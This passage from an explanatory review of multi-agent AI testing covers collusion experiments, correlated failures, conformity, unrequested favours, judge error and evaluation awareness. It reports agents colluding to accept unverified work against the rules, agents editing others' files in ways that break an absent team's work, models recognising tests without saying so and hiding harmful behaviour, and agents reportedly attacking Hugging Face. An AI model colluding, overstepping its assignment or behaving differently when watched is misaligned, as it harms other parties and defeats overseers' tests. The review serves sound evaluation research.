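
| | Coalition gains an advantage | Coalition gains no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages suggest collusion** | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" |
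| **Messages look innocent** | Hidden collusion, or luck | No sign of collusion |

The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they use it against anyone. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, but about half would rise by chance if the channel had no effect. The average rise was 0.31, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the study found no reliable change in what agents did. The judge's score rose by an average of 0.51, which was very unlikely to be chance.

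Nakamura and colleagues conclude in their abstract that most models show a propensity to collude when given a private channel. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that agents with a private channel write more messages that a judge considers collusive. They say much the same in an appendix, where they describe the effect as mainly attempted collusion. GPT-4.1-mini did gain a significant advantage over 50 runs, but they had picked it for its high score in the first ten.

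Agents can plan a coalition and then fail to carry it out. Kimi K2 agents instructed to collude gained little even when they chose first, and they passed over better options.

The judge may also mistake cooperation for collusion. In the study's example of unprompted collusion, one agent privately tells another which task it is claiming and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" This is sensible teamwork that helps the whole group. Writing style could also affect the judge's score, which didn't change for the terse Gemini 2.5 Flash but rose for the wordier Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 36 transcripts, the judge agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as a single rater did, so people may also find it hard to tell cooperation from collusion.

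A private channel also gives two agents more room to talk, which could help them choose well even if the channel weren't secret. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. Giving the same two agents an extra channel that everyone can read would separate the two.

In a separate test, the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward and had a monitor post any private coordination it found on the public board. The monitoring cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The researchers had told the monitor to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, whether or not it affected others, so it would probably stop some useful coordination too.

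### After the incentive has gone

Cahyono's main experiment, from October 2026, examines what happens once collusion has formed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a piece of code for bugs and then decide whether to accept the other's work. The rules let them accept only after seeing the complete log of what the other did. But each log is at least 2,000 characters long and each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. The agents earn points when their verdict matches whether the work was correct, and accepting usually earns more points than rejecting. An episode counts as collusive if both accept.

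Cahyono saved each pair's history once it had colluded twice, then resumed that history several times with one thing changed. This design is stronger than comparing different pairs because every version starts from the same history. The table gives the share of collusive episodes after the change, usually over five episodes, for 15 histories per model.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
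|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Stopping the reward had little effect on two of the models, even when they knew it had stopped. Pairs that had never had a reward didn't collude in any of their 450 episodes. The reward was therefore necessary for pairs to start colluding but not to continue, at least for five episodes. In a small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, pairs with their full history still colluded in 72% of episodes six to ten after the reward stopped. Pairs that could remember only the last five episodes had stopped colluding by then.

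When there was no reward, replacing one agent with a new copy of the same model ended joint acceptance of unverified work, because the new agent always rejected it. The remaining agent still accepted it in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models. When there was a reward, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini pairs colluded more often if one member had colluded before than if both were new. DeepSeek pairs colluded equally often in both cases.

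The remaining agent's behaviour suggests that some of what Cahyono calls collusion was just that agent's habit. An agent that keeps accepting work from a partner that rejects its own isn't acting on a mutual understanding. Q-learning sellers, by contrast, tend to stop colluding when they face a new rival, because each has adapted to one partner. Changing the partner is therefore a useful addition to the price-cut test. If the behaviour stays the same with a new partner, it probably doesn't depend on an understanding between the original two.

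It's also debatable how harmful this collusion was. Agents couldn't approve good work without breaking the rule, and GPT-6-Luna agents never lied when an auditor asked whether the log had arrived. The agents that had colluded also kept checking the work. When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty work, they accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. The results are good evidence that a shared habit can outlast its incentive, but weaker evidence that a price cartel would, especially since the market pilots couldn't test this. The habit also depended on the task. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped nearly ended their collusion, leaving 1 collusive episode in 25.

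### Whether the instructions produce the collusion

Agents told to maximise profit may collude simply because cartels are profitable. Anthropic's sellers were all maximising their own profits. The Arena's instructions also threaten underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

Runs with other instructions show that the objection is partly right. Colosseum's judge score rose by at least one point for 2 of 19 models when the pair had only a private channel, and for 15 of 19 when the researchers also told the pair to maximise its joint reward. Two other results also support the objection. Innocuous phrases affected how Fish and colleagues' sellers behaved, and Cahyono's unrewarded pairs did not collude.

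Besides its instructions, an agent's training and history affect whether it colludes. In the five Arena runs described above, Fable 5 proposed cartels, Opus 4.8 joined them and GPT-5.5 refused, although all three were competing for the same goal. After GPT-6-Luna agents had begun colluding, Cahyono removed the request to maximise reward from their instructions and told them that the reward had stopped. They still colluded in 59% of episodes, compared with 56% when the request stayed in.

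Forbidding collusion in an agent's prompt may not be enough to prevent it. Cahyono cites *Institutional AI* (2026), which studied markets where sellers choose how much to produce. In that study, a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt but worked when the system enforced it.

As with one-shot defection, the objection weakens claims about a model's inclinations more than predictions about how it will behave when businesses use it. A tester can study both by running the same market with different instructions: one that only tells the agent to run the shop, one that asks for profit, and one that asks for profit within competition law. The tester should run each version with and without a private channel between agents, because an instruction may affect their behavior only when they can talk to each other.

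Varying whether the agents expect anyone to monitor them would also help. Opus 4.8 once declined to raise prices with a rival because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs concluded that the model mostly seemed to fear the consequences when it refused to do something unethical. An agent like that might pass a test that mentions an auditor but join a cartel in a market without one.

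## Testing for coordination that nobody intended

Colluding agents gain something at another party's expense. Agents can also end up acting together when none of them gains and no designer or user asked for it. They may make the same choice separately because they are alike, copy one another, or do one another favours outside their assignments. A tester can begin to tell these apart by changing the group:

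| | Agents lose contact with each other | Half the agents run another model |
|---|---|---|
| **Same choice, made separately** | Continues | Weakens |
| **Copying** | Stops | May continue |
| **Favours** | Mostly stop | Depends on the models |

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) separates the first two causes in a similar way. Similar agents fail together because of how the system was built, while conformity develops as agents interact. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised joint work in July 2026, although they were meant to work separately on a test.

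### The same choice, made separately

In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents running the same model created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) called "mvp-game-loop", although they could have chosen almost any name. At least 153 of the 435 possible pairs of agents, or 35%, therefore chose the same name. The agents all started at the same moment, so they are unlikely to have copied each other.

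Other groups showed the same tendency. Several agents in several runs of a writing workshop, given no guidance on the subject, gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a group to each build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program, even though they could have discussed their plans. In the conflicting-orders experiment, every agent assumed the others were hostile.

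Identical habits can do more harm than a duplicate title when agents share a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

That ratio doesn't measure how much work the agents lost, because the system might have accepted few jobs even if they had taken turns. Running the queue again with an agreed rota would show how many it could accept. It's also unclear how many of the requests were due to the agents being similar. Once some agents ask constantly, the others have a reason to do the same, so a group of different models might have made just as many requests. Running the queue with mixed models would test this.

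### The chance that every agent fails

Owners often give a job to several agents so that one will catch what another misses. This works only if the agents fail on different jobs. If each of three agents fails on 20% of jobs and their failures are independent, all three fail on 0.2³ = 0.8% of jobs.

Now suppose that on some share of jobs, ρ, the agents all succeed or fail together, and on the rest they are independent. The correlation between any two agents' failures is then also ρ. If p is one agent's failure rate and N is the number of agents:

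- chance that all fail = ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × p^N

| Agents | Independent | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

With a correlation of 0.7, five agents are more than 400 times as likely to all fail as five independent ones, and adding another five barely reduces that risk. The exact figures depend on how the correlation arises. Another standard model, the beta-binomial, gives an 11% chance that all five agents fail, instead of 14%.

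The two correlations in the table are close to the ones that Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured for small models. Their agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Correlations averaged about 0.7 between copies of one model and 0.4 between different models. They convert a correlation into an effective number of independent agents:

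- effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.7 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.7) = 1.4 independent agents. A market of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%), and 40 copies did no better. The copies could see the market price, so they may have influenced one another. But Llama copies that ran separately still had a correlation of 0.59, so most of the correlation arises without contact between copies.

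Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference optimization, a stage of training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Each comparison is of the same model before and after the stage, which is good evidence that the stage caused the increase. The size of the effect may differ on other tasks, because the questions were about common misconceptions, which many models learn from the same texts.

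### Mixing models and correcting for chance

Models from different companies also share mistakes, but it's easy to overstate how many. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because every model's error includes the same outcome, even unrelated forecasts close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, so the high correlations are weak evidence of shared mistakes.

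Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for chance in a comparison of 38 models. They take every pairing of two models' attempts in which at least one is wrong, and count how often both give the same wrong answer. They then estimate how often this would happen by chance, given the two models' error rates and how strongly each question's wrong answers attract other models:

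- corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For example, if two models are each wrong 40% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 16% of pairings and at least one is wrong in 64%. Both are therefore wrong in a quarter of the pairings where at least one is wrong. If other pairs of models pick the same answer half the time when both are wrong, the expected agreement is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. An observed agreement of 0.30 then gives a corrected score of (0.30 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.2. Some of this excess agreement may still come from hard questions that nearly every model gets wrong, because the error rates are averages over all questions.

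The results are useful for choosing a second model to check the first one's work. Pairs whose answers to open-ended questions differed most in meaning scored 0.139, almost the same as the pairs that differed least (0.141). Tieman and Markou also measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' answers together, after allowing for which characters the answers used. Pairs with the least shared structure scored 0.086, compared with 0.167 for those with the most. The link between shared structure and score is only a correlation, and a fairly weak one, so it's safer to measure shared mistakes on the task itself.

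### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026) reported in August on a study of copying that *Science Advances* published that month. The study first appeared as De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024).

Each agent starts with one of two options, "k" or "z", and the group is evenly split between them. At each step, a randomly chosen agent sees a list of the other agents and their current options, then says which option it wants to support. Agents have no memory, get no reward and are not told to agree. Each agent gets ten turns on average. The researchers used meaningless letters because models strongly prefer "yes" to "no", and they swapped the letters at random to cancel any remaining preference.

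A single number, the majority force β, describes how strongly a model follows the others. If m is the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second:

- chance of choosing the first option = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

The function tanh produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose 60% of the group supports the first option, so m is 0.2. With β = 0, an agent ignores the others and chooses the first option 50% of the time. With β = 1, it chooses that option 60% of the time, as if it had copied one agent at random. With β = 3, it does so 77% of the time, so a small majority grows quickly.

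In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed unanimously in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew. The β needed for unanimity rises with group size. It is about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. β fell below the required value at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

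The result for 1,000 agents rests on less evidence than the results for smaller groups. In the preprint, De Marzo and colleagues timed how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree, but only in a single run. They inferred from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's high β at that size that 1,000 of its agents could agree.

The comparison with people is weaker still. It uses Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain a group of roughly 150 to 200 through personal relationships, but nobody gave people the agents' task, in which a person could count the list. The study shows that many models follow a visible majority, not that they coordinate better than people. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination and don't mean agents can already work together on complex tasks.

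#### What limits the size of the group

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even a narrow majority, however long the list was. GPT-4o followed narrow majorities less as the list grew, but this decline disappeared when Itkin put the totals in the prompt. When asked only which option was more common, GPT-4o answered correctly at any list length. It seems able to count a long list but doesn't reliably do so when making its own choice. A tester who shows agents a running total instead of a list may therefore get different results.

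The size limit also depends on what counts as agreement. Itkin requires only a lasting majority, which needs a β above 1, while De Marzo and colleagues require unanimity. DeepSeek's β stays at about 1.9 in groups of any size, so they can all sustain a majority, but only groups of up to about 45 agents can reach unanimity. The formula predicts that a much larger group would settle with about 97% of agents on one side.

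#### Where the group starts

Following the majority can keep a group in a position its members wouldn't otherwise reach. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of opinions and tested nine models. On one question about sex and gender, groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split always moved to the same side. When 90% started on the other side, nearly every run stayed there. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the agents returned to renewables from every starting point.

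The researchers call the first result misalignment, but here the word means only that a group's choice differs from the one it would make after an even start. They also added 35 agents that never changed their opinion. When they removed those agents, the original 50 stayed on the new side. The abstract describes such agents as small in number, but here they made up 41% of the enlarged group.

Group size can change which option wins as well as whether agents agree at all. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents met in pairs, earned points for choosing the same word and remembered their last five meetings. GPT-4o had no initial preference between the words in one pair, but the same word won in 60% of runs with groups of 3, 72% with groups of 10, 98% with groups of 100 and every run with groups of 1,000. Llama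 agents reversed their individual preference between two other words in groups of six or more. Testing one agent or one small group would not have revealed either effect.

Copying is easier to recognise as an error when there is a correct answer. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test in which models always matched the lengths of lines correctly when alone. They began to give wrong answers when told that a group had given those answers, especially a group of "scientists" or "judges".

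### Favours outside the assignment

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, measured how often agents help each other in ways their instructions don't provide for. Two agents running the same model had separate tasks and no shared reward. If one needed a change to the other's files, it was supposed to ask a reviewer. The researchers then made the reviewer unavailable and counted a favour whenever the files' owner made the change instead. They used a set of small artificial programs, FavorBench, and an adapted version of CooperBench. These are averages over four models, including GPT-6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5:

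| | FavorBench | Adapted CooperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Series of tasks with at least one favour | 59% | 95% |
| Tasks with a favour | 47% | 70% |
| Tasks with an unrequested favour | 24% | 11% |

A favour counts as unrequested here if the agent in need had asked only the reviewer, in a channel the helper could also read. No FavorBench agent helped without some request. The rates also apply only when the reviewer is missing and the task is nearly impossible without help, so they are weak evidence of how often agents do favours under ordinary conditions.

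In FavorBench tasks where the obvious change would break an absent team's work, 44% of favours broke it, although a safe alternative always existed. For Claude, the figure was close to zero. Claude also did the fewest favours in FavorBench but the most in CooperBench, so how often a model does favours in one setting does not reliably predict how often it will in another.

In further tests with GPT-6-Luna, removing the shared channel cut the favours from 86% of tasks to 20%. It also ended the unrequested ones, which was almost inevitable because owners could no longer see requests addressed to the reviewer. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer left the rate at 61%, while telling them to edit only what their own task required cut it to zero.

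Favours also disappeared when owners had only 4 turns per task instead of 15. When owners with 4 turns were told to help if possible, the rate was 87%, so the owners had been able to help but had put their own work first. A tester who gives agents just enough time for their own tasks could wrongly conclude that they never do favours.

### Comparing connected and isolated groups

A tester can find out how much agreement comes from communication by running the same task with agents that can communicate and agents that can't. For example, agents in groups of ten might each choose one of five website designs.

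| Condition | Pairs of agents with the same design |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 20% |
| Isolated, same model and instructions | 40% |
| Isolated, same model, varied instructions and files | 32% |
| Isolated, mixed models | 26% |
| Connected, same model and instructions | 85% |

Two agents choosing independently would match 40% of the time if each had a 60% probability of choosing the same favourite design and a 10% probability of choosing each of the other four (0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40). The 40% is therefore the right baseline for the connected groups, which matched 85% of the time. Using the 20% expected from random choice would attribute 65 percentage points to contact instead of 45.

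If the connected groups all settle on the design that isolated agents favour, contact has strengthened an existing preference, but if different groups settle on different designs, the agents are probably following whoever chose first. Ten connected agents may make only one decision between them, so many small groups give better evidence than one large one.

The two conditions should differ only in whether the agents have contact, a requirement that Anthropic's search for security flaws did not meet. Isolated agents may also share an environment, and Anderson points out that a misleading feature of a common website or code repository could make many of them fail at once. Varying the files as well as the instructions helps reveal this kind of failure.

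Giving agents different contexts can reduce their similarity almost as much as using different models. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama distinct roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Mixing in a second model brought it to 0.40. A tester who finds the same failure in every copy should therefore rerun the test with the number of agents and the mix of models, instructions and histories that the owner plans to use.

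## Deciding what a result shows outside the test

An owner choosing agents for shared work would like a quick game to predict how a long project will go. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested this most directly in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They put 41 open-weight models (which anyone can download) through six games, then had teams running the same models write scientific reports.

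### Whether games predict teamwork

For each report, four teams in turn prepared the data, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote up the findings, all on a shared budget. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew what a correct report should contain. A judge model scored the reports on accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows how much each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when a model shows one standard deviation more of a given behaviour in a game.

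| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributing to the group's pool | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Contributing towards a shared target | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Taking from a common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| The same, when members can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
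| Withdrawing supplies for one's own part of a joint product | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

These figures control for the other games, the model's size, whether it reasons before answering, and its scores on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

According to the abstract, models that coordinate well write better reports on all three measures, but the table doesn't support this. High effort is associated with reports that are slightly more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. Models that give more to their group write less accurate and less complete reports.

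Only the last behaviour has the same sign throughout, and it's hard to call it selfish or cooperative. In that game, a worker withdraws supplies to improve its part of the product. If all ten workers withdraw 5 units each, the product fails. If they withdraw 6 each, it succeeds, and anything above that is wasted, so withdrawing more is cooperative only up to that point.

The two largest numbers, +0.651 and −0.520, are probably inflated. They come from almost the same game, and including two overlapping measures in one equation can produce large effects that mostly cancel out. When Kumar and colleagues estimated the game behaviour separately from the report scores, the two figures shrank to +0.418 and −0.261.

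Even a consistent correlation across models wouldn't show that making a model more cooperative improves its teamwork, because models differ in many ways that the controls may miss. Kumar and colleagues accept this and call their result a predictive association. One of their experiments also counts against a simple causal link. Telling agents to consider what others were thinking made them play the games more cooperatively, but it had no clear effect on the accuracy or quality of their reports and raised completeness by only 0.023. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) is better suited to the causal question because it changes agents' personality traits and measures how the team performs.

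The games are quick enough for a first screening, since 20 rounds of all six take about as long as three reports. A tester could check whether the games can screen a new model by fitting the equation to some of the 41 models and seeing how well it predicts the rest.

### Results that depend on wording or software

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the prompt described a strategic player in a short paragraph, but only 23.0% when it gave the description as a bulleted list. The content was almost the same, although the list made "while staying competitive" a separate instruction, which may have added emphasis.

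The same change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points when it played against four simple programs, compared with 75 when it played a copy of itself. Testing one agent at a time would therefore have understated the effect for GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and overstated it for DeepSeek V3.2.

Kumar and colleagues found that rewording their games had almost no effect on average across 41 models, but the average would also be close to zero if the new wording made some models more cooperative and others less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models tend to free-ride in public goods games, even when the prompt described the game as a community project. This check is weak, though, because the paper ran the reworded version only once. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear difference between reasoning models and others.

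The software around a model (its harness or scaffold) controls what the model sees, which tools it has and when it stops. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45.9% of a set of programming tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. Even a 9.5-point gap between two harnesses explains less than 1% of the variation in success if about half of all attempts succeed. This result may therefore be consistent with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which found that the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

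How much the harness matters also varies between tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared model rankings produced with different harnesses, and agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. All of these tests used single agents. The harness could matter more in a group, where it also controls who acts first and how messages arrive.

If a result changes more between two wordings or harnesses than between the two models being compared, it may not hold outside the test. A tester who wants to compare models should use several wordings and harnesses and report the full range of results. An owner who has already chosen a system can test that system with its real prompt.

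### Counting runs instead of agents

Suppose a tester runs five simulations with 20 agents each, and the share of agents that cooperate is 90%, 40%, 70%, 20% and 80%.

| What the tester counts | Sample | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Runs | 5 | 60% | 24% to 96% |

The first interval is far too narrow. Agents in one run react to each other, so one early defection can spread to all 20 agents, and counting it 20 times doesn't add evidence. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reducing each run to one number and calculating the uncertainty from those.

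*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) found correlations of up to 0.129 in groups of eight copies of one model. At that correlation, the earlier formula gives an effective number of independent agents of 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.129) = 4.2 for a group of eight, and about seven for a group of 50. The correlation was slightly below zero in some conditions, so counting every copy as independent isn't always a serious overcount, but a tester can't know this in advance.

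Their main experiment shows why the choice of control matters. Agents discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of agents given the same instructions that hadn't talked. Agents that reasoned alone for 30 rounds also shifted, by about three-quarters as much, and the remaining difference could be chance. Most of the shift may therefore come from long activity rather than contact with other agents.

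Three runs per condition are too few to support a comparison on their own. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10, however large the difference. Five runs per condition allow values down to 0.008. With only one run, a tester can measure how much the agents in it differ, but not how much another run would differ from it. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) used one run for most of its tests and resampled the agents to estimate uncertainty. For repeated runs, it used the better method of resampling whole runs first and then the agents within them.

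The right unit also depends on the question. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that in a comparison of many models, the unit is the model. Kumar and colleagues have 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but only 41 models, and each model's game behaviour is the same in all its combinations. Their published equation has no term for other traits shared by reports from the same model, so the study's intervals are probably too narrow.

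### Judge models that misread transcripts

Kumar and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, more thoroughly than most. A second judge, made by Google, scored 1,239 of the same conditions, and two experts rated 50 reports.

| | Completeness | Quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two judges | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Agreement between the two experts (kappa, at most 1) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
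| Judge's average distance from the experts, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Agreement was lowest on accuracy, which is probably what an owner cares about most. OpenAI's model also scored accuracy more harshly than Google's, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.40. Scores from studies with different judges therefore aren't comparable, even if the judges rank reports similarly.

An error of 0.76 is about a fifth of the scale, while the associations with accuracy in the first table are at most 0.065. Random errors of that size would mostly average out over thousands of reports, but errors that depend on a model's writing style wouldn't, because they would affect all of that model's reports in the same way.

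Judges that look for rare behaviour can also greatly exaggerate how common it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain a lie, and a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It flags 45 + 95 = 140 transcripts and reports a rate of 14%, when the true rate is 5%. If people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts, the tester can estimate both error rates and correct the result:

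- true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. Checking only the flagged transcripts would miss the lies that the judge overlooked. The correction also assumes that people can recognise the behaviour, which is doubtful for collusion, since Colosseum's human raters often disagreed. When a program can check the outcome, as with a merged file or a double-booked calendar, it's better to use the program than a judge.

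### Agents that recognise the test

Some models can usually tell when they are being tested but rarely say so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Searching transcripts for such remarks can therefore miss most cases in which a model recognizes a test. Reading transcripts may also be getting less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that tests of models before their release indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

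Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour becomes more common when researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they induce it. Tests for such behaviour may therefore make models look safer than they are. Results from a cooperation game could be biased in either direction, because an agent might help if it thinks someone is grading its character, or defect if it thinks no real person will lose anything.

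A tester can make the same task look more or less like a test and see whether behaviour changes, or compare the results with logs from real use. Apollo Research (2026) recommends giving outside evaluators access to a model's internal workings, partly because models don't always say when they're aware of being tested. With that access, evaluators can alter the model's internal activity and check whether the model still behaves well.

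### How long a result lasts

A finding can become outdated quickly. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, but a tester who had seen only the older models might have concluded that agents can't settle such conflicts themselves. The initial sabotage occurred with every model. A tester has to rerun a test to find out which of its results still hold.

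Including one of the old models in the rerun helps keep a change in the test from being mistaken for progress. GPT-4.1, for example, scored much higher on the second version of the marketplace bargaining test than on the first.

Developers publish few results that an owner could use instead. Apart from the basic tests for Opus 5, the only multi-agent test in system cards as of August was Vending-Bench Arena, which puts agents in competing businesses and so can't show how they would behave as colleagues. Anderson argues that tests of single agents can't replace multi-agent tests, because a group may be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, some used methods that other agents had shared on a hidden message board.

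### What a report should disclose

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) called on researchers to test how much their conclusions depend on such choices. Ye and colleagues propose an "audit card" on which researchers state their claim, list the changes they will try, and separate those that should affect the result from those that shouldn't. For example, if cooperation depends on who can talk to whom, that limits where the claim applies. But a result that changes when the prompt uses bullet points may be about the prompt rather than the agents.

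Together with the problems above, this suggests that a trustworthy report should disclose:

- The exact claim, and the models, partners and settings it covers.
- Each model's version and the date of the runs. In Zheng, Luo and Luu's DeepSeek comparison, the agents that talked and those that didn't ran under different version names, so the model may also have differed.
- Every prompt in full. The public goods prompt that Kumar and colleagues published mentions eight members in groups of five. This may be only a printing error, but readers can spot it because the prompt is public.
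- The harness, tools, memory and token budget, and how the program treats invalid answers. Ye and colleagues counted unreadable answers as defection after one retry, which could lower a model's cooperation rate.
- The baselines, including the solo score behind any coordination gap, and whether any users were simulated.
- The number of independent runs and the result of each, including failed or excluded runs.
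- Who or what scored the results, with error rates from a sample that people checked.
- How often agents appeared to recognise the test, and whether those runs turned out differently.
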